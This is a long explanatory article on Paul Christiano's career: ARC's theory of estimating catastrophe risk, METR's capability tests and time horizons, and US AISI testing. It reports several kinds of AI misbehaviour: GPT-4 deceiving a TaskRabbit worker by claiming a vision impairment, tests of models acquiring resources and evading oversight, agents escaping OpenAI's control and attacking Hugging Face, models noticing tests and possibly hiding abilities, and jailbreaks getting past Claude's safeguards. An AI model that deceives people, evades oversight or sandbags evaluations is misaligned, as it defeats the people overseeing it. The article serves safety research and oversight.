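The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling after 1/ε² runs. G must be mechanistic and take no more computing time than those runs, up to a constant factor. "Short" means π is at most a constant factor longer than θ.

This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and asking for the average output in that context. The error then has to be small on average over all contexts, and π is too short to contain an answer for each. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't completely precise.

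ARC researcher Mike Winer illustrated the idea with prime factors in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), his personal account of ARC's agenda. In his example, a whole number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value over all numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 with the value +1 and 480 with −1. These values add up to 40, so sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two values should balance and average zero. It counts the 1,000 known values but doesn't assume that the rest resemble them, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

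The mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong if the numbers have some hidden pattern. ARC claims that someone could then correct the estimate by pointing out the pattern. The caution makes more sense for an AI than for whole numbers, since a deceptive model may behave well on exactly the inputs people test.

Although the principle asks only for a tie with sampling, ARC expects a method that never loses to win by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. ARC's example is a checking program that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose that each holds on one input in a million, and that an analysis of the network shows them to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

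10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Estimating each of the three conditions separately takes about a million runs, or three million in all, but multiplying those estimates is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The explanation therefore has to establish how the conditions are related, which is the hard part in a real network.

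### Results on random networks

The entry *Heuristic explanations* in Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), estimates that one to ten people work full-time on the agenda, and names Mark Xu, Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte and George Robinson among them. The estimate is rough, since Arb Research reports spending only about two hours on each entry. ARC Evals, which tested AI models, was part of the same organisation but did separate work. A physicist who spent two weeks at ARC's Berkeley office in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that it resembled a university computer science group, with much of the day spent arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC usually hires people after a ten-week trial.

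The group began with problems that involve no training. It found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for estimating properties of several random mathematical objects, such as the volume of the region where many randomly placed half-spaces overlap. It then moved on to random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and, in ARC's version, replaces negative results with zero. Their weights are random rather than learned.

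ARC estimates the networks' average output by cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. They include means, variances and covariances, as well as more complicated relationships among three or more quantities. ARC starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, approximates the cumulants after the first layer, and repeats this for each later layer until it reaches the output.

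A single unit shows why this can beat sampling. If its input follows a standard normal distribution and it replaces negative values with zero, calculus gives its exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a whole network the distributions soon stop being normal, so ARC must track more cumulants or accept a larger error. The method beats sampling in wide networks, which have many units in each layer, but it breaks down in deep ones, as ARC acknowledged when it launched a public contest in 2026 to find a better method.

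Entrants to the White-Box Estimation Challenge received the weights of random networks and had to estimate their average outputs as accurately as possible within a fixed amount of computation. They could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use AI models. In the warm-up, the networks had 8 layers of 256 units, and the best entries seem to have extended ARC's method by combining its estimates with small trained networks.

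The next round opened on 18 June with $50,000 in prizes and networks four times deeper, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC expected the extra depth to reward a more thorough mechanistic analysis, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive, and offered another $100,000. Each entry could use about 2.2 trillion operations per network, enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 random inputs. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

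The result with 32 layers shows that ARC's methods were not yet competitive on random networks of that depth, and large language models often have more layers. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist. Studies of trained networks often explain part of a behaviour but leave a mass of messy detail that nobody can account for. ARC expects the same kind of detail in random networks, and it is starting with them because it wants to be able to handle that detail before adding what training contributes. It has made some progress on two-layer networks in which training sets only the second layer of weights.

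### Two bets

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says its plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have found. When a simulation of billiard balls shows them gathering at one end of the table, for example, somebody usually works out why. If Christiano is right, neural networks differ from other computations only in being far more complicated.

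ARC's other bet is that finding the explanation takes little more computing than finding the behaviour. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not. Mathematicians both discover and explain patterns by hand. Since gradient descent discovers the much more complex patterns inside a network, he hopes it could also find the explanations. ARC would build up π while the network trains. If that took as much computing as the training, a safe model would need twice as much computing to train as an unsafe one, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

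ARC aims to record each piece of a network's structure as training adds it, because the finished network might be impossible to understand. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with identical outputs a scrambled version came from. If training hid a model's workings in this way, analysing the finished weights could be hopeless.

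ARC wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. MIRI's Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of training, arguing that training against a detector partly teaches a model to avoid detection. ARC's approach works only if the model can't lower the estimate without becoming safer. ARC hopes to ensure this by adding everything the model learns to its explanation of the model, so that if the model made a plan based on a fact unknown to people, the plan would still affect the estimate. This would answer Yudkowsky's objection if it worked, but ARC has not yet shown it working on a trained model of any size.

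Winer acknowledged that ARC did not know what form an explanation of learned structure should take, though its best guess was some kind of compression. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, has a very short description in principle: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But rebuilding AlphaZero from that description would mean repeating all of its training, so a useful explanation would also need longer programs that run faster. Winer wrote that ARC had not found a single non-trivial problem of this type that it fully understood, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

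### Facts about the world

Matolcsi worried most about what a network learns from its data. A language model given the word "Barack" continues with "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to take some such facts as given. But it could also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, and that regularity might conceal deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

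Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would waste computing time. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to safety. At the time, ARC planned to score each possible explanation by importance and find the most important ones first, but Matolcsi pointed out that nobody knew how to define the score. An ARC researcher who replied to him in 2025 came to agree that no realistic use of the research could avoid the problem of facts learned from data.

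ARC once let explanations take some logical facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. By 2026 it had come to think that an explanation must cover everything that follows from computation alone, and may take as given only facts about where the inputs come from. So ARC should be able to work out from a chess program's internals how much less often the program will win after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing many games. ARC prefers the simplest facts about the inputs. "Obama" following "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. ARC also thinks it no longer needs to score explanations by importance. The explanation would describe the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would handle the remaining details by using more computing time.

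In Winer's account, ARC is willing to learn about the inputs by sampling because natural inputs haven't been shaped to fool anyone, whereas training has shaped a model's weights to look good to people. Only observation can show how often users ask for help with homework rather than with relationships, but ARC would still need a mechanistic estimate of what the model does with those requests. ARC has tried this on paper in very simple cases. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and use it to calculate the network's average output. This gives a smaller error than running the network on the same samples and averaging its outputs.

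ARC's reply to Matolcsi defines more clearly what its research must explain, but ARC admits that this also makes the task bigger. ARC can no longer dismiss an unexplained part of a chess program as a brute fact. It regards this as an advantage because the research should now succeed or fail sooner. ARC has not yet explained a trained network even in a closed setting such as a board game, where the problem of real-world data doesn't arise.

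ARC would also need to define precisely the behaviour it wants to train for. One difficulty is getting an AI to improve a person's situation rather than make the person believe it is better, which is the same problem as that of the vault and the cameras. Winer called this the most neglected part of the agenda and expected that ARC would not be able to test any answer for years.

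## Testing AI models for dangerous abilities, from ARC Evals to METR

ARC's theoretical research was years away from producing anything a developer could use, while companies kept releasing stronger models. In 2022 Christiano brought in Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI, to start a second programme at ARC. It became known as ARC Evals and ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by acting autonomously or aiding attacks.

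The programme followed from Christiano's view that dangerous abilities would appear in weaker systems before they could cause a catastrophe. These early signs help only if someone tests for them, and a company about to sell a model has reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favourably, while outside testers have less to lose if the result is bad.

Testing also let ARC set aside its hardest problem for a while. Its theorists wanted to know whether a model was being honest, but nobody could check that. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tells it to do something harmful. If a model can't copy itself to another server even when it tries, it won't escape that way, regardless of its goals.

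### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnes described how ARC had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude. ARC did not think the models of the time could pose very large risks, but thought this could change quickly. It tested for the ability to gain resources and evade human oversight without help. ARC chose this ability because it is part of some of the simplest scenarios for how an AI takeover might happen, though an AI could be dangerous without it, or have it and still be unable to take over.

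ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers asked whether such a system, starting on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They tested parts of the problem separately, such as installing a language model on a new server or writing a phishing message to a particular person, and kept control of any step that might do harm.

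As ARC had expected, neither model could do the whole task. Both had some success with parts of it, including browsing the internet, getting people to do things for them and making long-term plans, but they weren't reliable.

The best-known part of the tests involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 lied to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get his help with the puzzle. According to ARC's record, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because the model could not browse it unaided. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4, which the researchers had asked to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told him that it had a vision impairment. The story is usually retold as though GPT-4 had decided to hire the worker itself.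 The episode is good evidence that the model could deceive someone in pursuit of a task, but not that it could run such a scheme alone.

The negative result had limits too. ARC did not test the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, and it did not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. Someone with more time, better tools or access to fine-tuning might have got the model to do more.

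Some readers thought the tests were reckless. Christiano answered that they were much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than releasing GPT-4, let alone training its successor. He thought underestimating models was a bigger risk than causing an accident while testing them, but he agreed that testers would need to be more careful with smarter models and with fine-tuning.

ARC Evals separated from ARC in 2023. By December it was an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), a self-published book. Barnes continued to lead it. Christiano served as a technical adviser and board member, but METR's *Paul Christiano* page now lists him as no longer affiliated.

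### Responsible scaling policies

Shortly before changing its name to METR, Barnes's group proposed that companies decide in advance how to respond to test results, by adopting what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies which AI abilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up AI without better protections.

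A company might decide that a model able to give serious help to a bioweapons programme needs security good enough to stop a determined thief. It would then test each new model for that ability and pause if the ability appeared before the security was ready. Because the pause depends on a measurement, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the rule.

Christiano had helped refine the idea, and he defended it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought even preliminary policies, such as Anthropic's, reduced risk by making protective measures urgent and a pause more likely if a company could not put those measures in place quickly enough. He guessed a very good policy, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold. That guess assumed that clear signs of danger would probably come before any catastrophe, and that companies would then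 either manage the risk or stop.

One commenter called the tenfold figure wild, arguing that how AI turns out depends largely on how hard the underlying problems are. The objection has merit. Suppose half of all the risk comes from worlds in which alignment is so hard that no protection a company would accept can work. A policy that removed all the other risk would only halve the total. A tenfold reduction is possible only if at most a tenth of the risk comes from such worlds. Christiano is therefore assuming that MIRI is probably wrong about how hard alignment is.

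MIRI objected that these policies let a company keep building stronger models until a test detects a dangerous ability, and it did not trust the tests to do so in time. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI governance at MIRI, wrote that arguments for a system's safety often assume that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. Such arguments also often assume that testers will see precursors of a dangerous ability before the ability itself arrives.

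Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests can establish the minimum a model is able to do, but not the maximum. If GPT-4 fails to set up a copy of itself, it may be unable to, or nobody may have found the right prompt yet. They also did not think tests could reliably forecast what the next model would do. They still considered tests valuable, but not as the main way of keeping AI safe.

Christiano conceded much of this. He wrote that even very good policies would leave some risk, and that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce it further. He expected such a pause to be politically difficult and costly, and did not want it to be the only option. He thought responsible scaling policies could achieve most of the benefit while appealing to people who did not share his fears.

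He also did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, since some companies would not adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee those that did. METR likewise called them a first step that safety-minded companies could take on their own, and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. So both sides wanted governments to act. Christiano hoped that company policies would make good laws easier to pass, while critics feared that they would make it harder by letting companies write the standard and then judge whether they had met it.

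### Measuring the length of tasks

A policy with thresholds needs a way to measure how close a model is to them. The early tests produced little more than a list of tasks a model had completed or failed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, a measure METR has used ever since. It is how long a human expert needs to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time.

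METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t. In simplified form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

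METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long a model works by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do a day of an employee's job, because the timed professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and the tasks have clear goals that a computer can score. The 50% success rate is an average over very different cases. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks near that length it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

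| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | | METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | | Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* |

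The figures aren't exactly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks along the way. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and METR added much longer ones in November. The growth is still very large. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon grew almost fourfold a year. Faisal reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March, she thought this prediction was much too conservative.

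In his earlier argument with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected AI abilities to rise gradually enough for people to see them coming, and on these tasks they have. But a tenfold increase each year leaves little time to act on a warning, and a smooth trend in software tasks doesn't rule out a sudden jump in some other ability.

The measure also works less well as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks, but METR had to estimate how long most of them would take a human. Paying experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

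ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such guesses matter by rerunning the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. The rate of progress is therefore better established than the level any one model has reached, which makes it harder to apply a policy that depends on a model crossing a fixed threshold.

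Another weakness is that METR's main tasks have answers a computer can check. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, and a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times longer than Google's figure of about nine minutes. These extrapolations are not METR's measurements, and METR had said that agents do worse on messy work. Still, a reader who takes "a work week" to mean a week of somebody's job will badly overestimate what these models can do.

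### What METR depends on

METR can test unreleased models only with the companies' permission and on their terms. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, ran five tasks, and was not paid. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text. METR tested whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

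METR has since obtained far more access, but it cannot freely publish what it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

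The same dependence affected an investigation in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spend six days on its premises studying how the agents had behaved. It invited them back twice when they asked for better data. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the investigators' worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

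METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR could study this incident because OpenAI agreed, but a company with more to hide could refuse.

Someone also has to act when a test goes badly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it. Companies also don't always say what a bad result would look like. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies often publish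 strong scores on tests of biological and hacking skills without explaining why those scores mean a model is safe. Only governments can compel a company to submit to tests or to stop, and Christiano went to work on government testing in 2024.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and more access and stronger laws would not solve this last problem. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it found places where the model reasoned that it was probably in a test. A model that notices this can behave better than it otherwise would, or hide its abilities. Christiano's argument that training selects against systems that hold back is only partly reassuring, because a model could do its best throughout training and hold back only in the tests that decide whether its developer may release it.

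In 2023, ARC could treat GPT-4's failure at a task as a sign that it lacked the ability, since nothing suggested that the model could fail on purpose. If a model might do so, testers also need to know whether it is really trying. That problem is close to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC's theorists began with.

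## Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute

On 16 April 2024 NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced that Christiano would be head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Biden administration had set up the institute in November 2023 to carry out parts of the president's executive order on AI. Christiano had argued that tests could warn governments in time for them to act, and in his new job he could try to produce such warnings within the US government.

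According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models, the most advanced of the day, focusing on abilities of national security concern. He would also advise on how to run these tests and on measures to make models safer or more secure. Elizabeth Kelly directed the institute, and Elham Tabassi was its chief technology officer.

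NIST works on measurement and writes standards, which companies mostly follow by choice. The institute was also small. In March 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish it, only about a third more than MIRI had spent in 2020.

### The dispute over his appointment

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano was appointed. VentureBeat cited "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly ordered his appointment directly, and one source alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

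The complaint was about Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should take priority. Employees reportedly feared these links would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism often argue that its concern with human extinction draws attention from harms that people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

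VentureBeat did not name anyone who had threatened to resign, say how many had, or make clear whether its sources worked at NIST. It asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment, but the article contains no reply from them. In April, Ars Technica treated the staff opposition as a rumour and called VentureBeat's report controversial, in a passage that Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes. Ars Technica also reported a wider worry that hiring a so-called AI doomer might encourage unscientific thinking at NIST. According to a copy of the article on NewsBlur, it cited Christiano's often misread "50 percent" chance of doom as evidence of his views.

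Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, speaking on the record, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work the executive order required, including on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. He also sympathised with the scientists, saying that NIST had always done careful, well-grounded measurement and that nobody knew how to set up tests for hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists.

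Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, and the department's announcement did not address the reported threats to resign. She said that the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer", and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, said the new leaders would help establish the "measurement science" behind safe AI. Kaushik's comments and the department's defence are on record, but the reports of threats to resign and rushed hiring come from unnamed sources.

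Another dispute about the institute is documented, though it did not involve Christiano. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties criticised NIST for a lack of transparency over planned research grants. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. The dispute makes some unease among the staff plausible, but it doesn't confirm that anyone threatened to leave.

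Kaushik's question about hypothetical risks was fair, and the institute partly answered it with its first tests. These measured how well models could hack, answer biology questions and write software, mostly using benchmarks that other researchers had published. None of the tests estimated the chance of an AI takeover, which made the work easier to defend as measurement but left out much of what Christiano was most worried about.

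### Access by agreement

The institute first needed access to companies' models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

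Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. A company that had signed could withdraw, and others could decline to take part. According to Fortune (2025), Google, Apple and Meta had also agreed to help the institute develop guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not.

Once they had a model, the American and British testers ran early versions of their tests on a set of practice tasks. They checked the results for faults in the setup that might be limiting the model's performance, then corrected the instructions and software. Next they ran the full tests, reviewed the results and gave the developer their initial findings before it released the model. A public report came out only afterwards.

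The practice round partly addressed the objection from MIRI's Barnett and Thiergart that tests can show the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. It removed some failures caused by a bad setup. But the testers had the models only for a limited period, and they expected later users to discover better techniques.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The most detailed account of the method is the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes ran separate tests of the model's skill at biology, hacking and software development, and of how well its safeguards resisted misuse.

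The American institute tested hacking with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. In each challenge the model had to break into or decode something to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. The testers' program sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model reasoned in writing and proposed a command, which the program ran on an isolated virtual machine before sending back the result. This continued until the model submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages.

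The institute gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a reasonable measure of the danger, because someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and can keep trying. Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5%), and the best of three comparison models solved 14 (35%). Claude's individual attempts succeeded 26.5% of the time.

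One challenge out of 40 is too small a difference to rank the models. The standard error of Claude's score, which shows how much it might have varied with a different choice of challenges, is roughly

√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 percentage points, about three times the gap between the two models.

The report gives the fastest human team's time on each challenge in the original competition. Claude solved nine of the 11 challenges that had taken people 11 minutes or less. No model solved any of the 16 that had taken longer than 75 minutes. Halving the limit to 50 messages lowered Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point, so letting it work longer would probably not have helped much. Better tools or a larger budget might have helped more, since the testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

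In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on questions about laboratory protocols, cloning and scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it could run code, but much worse when it couldn't. Testing the model alone would therefore have missed an ability available to any user with ordinary software. Multiple-choice questions are very different from laboratory work, and the institutes suggested studies in which people carry out real procedures with a model's help.

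The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The main results are in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

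| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

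The model o1 was clearly ahead only on the public hacking challenges, where it solved three cryptography problems that no other model could. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools, so its other scores may be too low.

The scores do not reliably show progress from one test to the next. The upgraded Claude, one of the comparison models for o1, had scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in November 2024, but in December the best comparison model scored only 49% on tasks that NIST described in the same terms. Either the institute left Claude out of that comparison, or Claude's score fell when something in the setup changed.

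The most worrying finding was about Claude's safeguards, which are supposed to make it refuse harmful requests. The American testers got past them in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safeguards. The British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, routinely succeeded. Other companies' models had the same weakness.

### What the post could do

Anthropic received the findings before it released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024. The public received them on 19 November, four weeks after the release. The findings on o1 came out 13 days after its release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its report on o1 but did not include the results. Outsiders therefore could not use either set of findings to argue against a release.

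The institutes did not make that argument. They warned readers not to treat their results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate for release, which was sensible because they had covered only a few kinds of risk. The warning also means that no score would have counted as a failure. The institute's reports set no thresholds like those in the responsible scaling policies that Christiano had supported.

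If the institute had found a model that could greatly help someone build a biological weapon, it could have told the developer and other parts of the government, but it had no power to delay the model's release. MIRI wants governments to prohibit the training of such models under an international agreement that they would verify and enforce.

For Christiano's purposes, the institute still had advantages over a private testing group such as METR. It could bring in government experts on hacking and disease, and its findings could reach officials who did have legal powers. The 2024 tests provide little evidence of how those officials would have responded to a serious warning, because Claude and o1 performed at about the level of models already on sale.

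Christiano's own share of this work is hard to determine. He describes himself on his website as the institute's former technical lead, and the OpenAI Foundation credits him with work on evaluating frontier models and on ways to reduce their risks. The title page of the Claude report names only the institutes. He can reasonably take some credit for the direction of the American testing, but nothing in the report connects him with a particular test or result.

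### From AISI to CAISI

The institute's future became uncertain after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Most of its staff were recent hires still on probation, and Fortune reported in February that planned layoffs might end it. The institute survived, but on 3 June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

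In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. It is unclear which limits he meant, since the institute's agreements with companies had always been voluntary.

CAISI kept much of the old institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for abilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention loss of control, though AISI's published tests had not measured it directly either. CAISI's new tasks included assessing AI systems from rival countries and looking for backdoors in them.

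The institute's international role changed more. The Biden administration had hired a head of international engagement to help countries agree on testing and standards. Lutnick wanted CAISI to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and make sure the United States dominated international AI standards.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw it as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. The testing programme, where Christiano worked, changed less and fits MacKenzie's reading better, while the instructions on foreign regulation better fit Carvao's.

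The centre became less stable in 2026. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without giving a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). In June the House Science Committee (2026) had drafted a bill that would require the commerce secretary to establish a similar centre within NIST. Such a law would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre or change its purpose.

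By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Unnamed sources in the same report, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), said that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, political staff may now have more influence over its work. The end of publication is a more certain loss, because outsiders could check the 2024 tests only by reading the published methods and scores.

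### Christiano's later role

Christiano stayed through the change of administration. He writes that he was technical lead at both AISI and CAISI, so he must have kept that role for some time after June 2025. He then became a technical adviser (the OpenAI Foundation says senior technical adviser). A biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives the adviser's title and describes his leadership of ARC in the past tense, so the change came before he returned to ARC in 2026. None of these biographies gives an exact date. His NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), still has his original title because the agency last updated it in April 2024.

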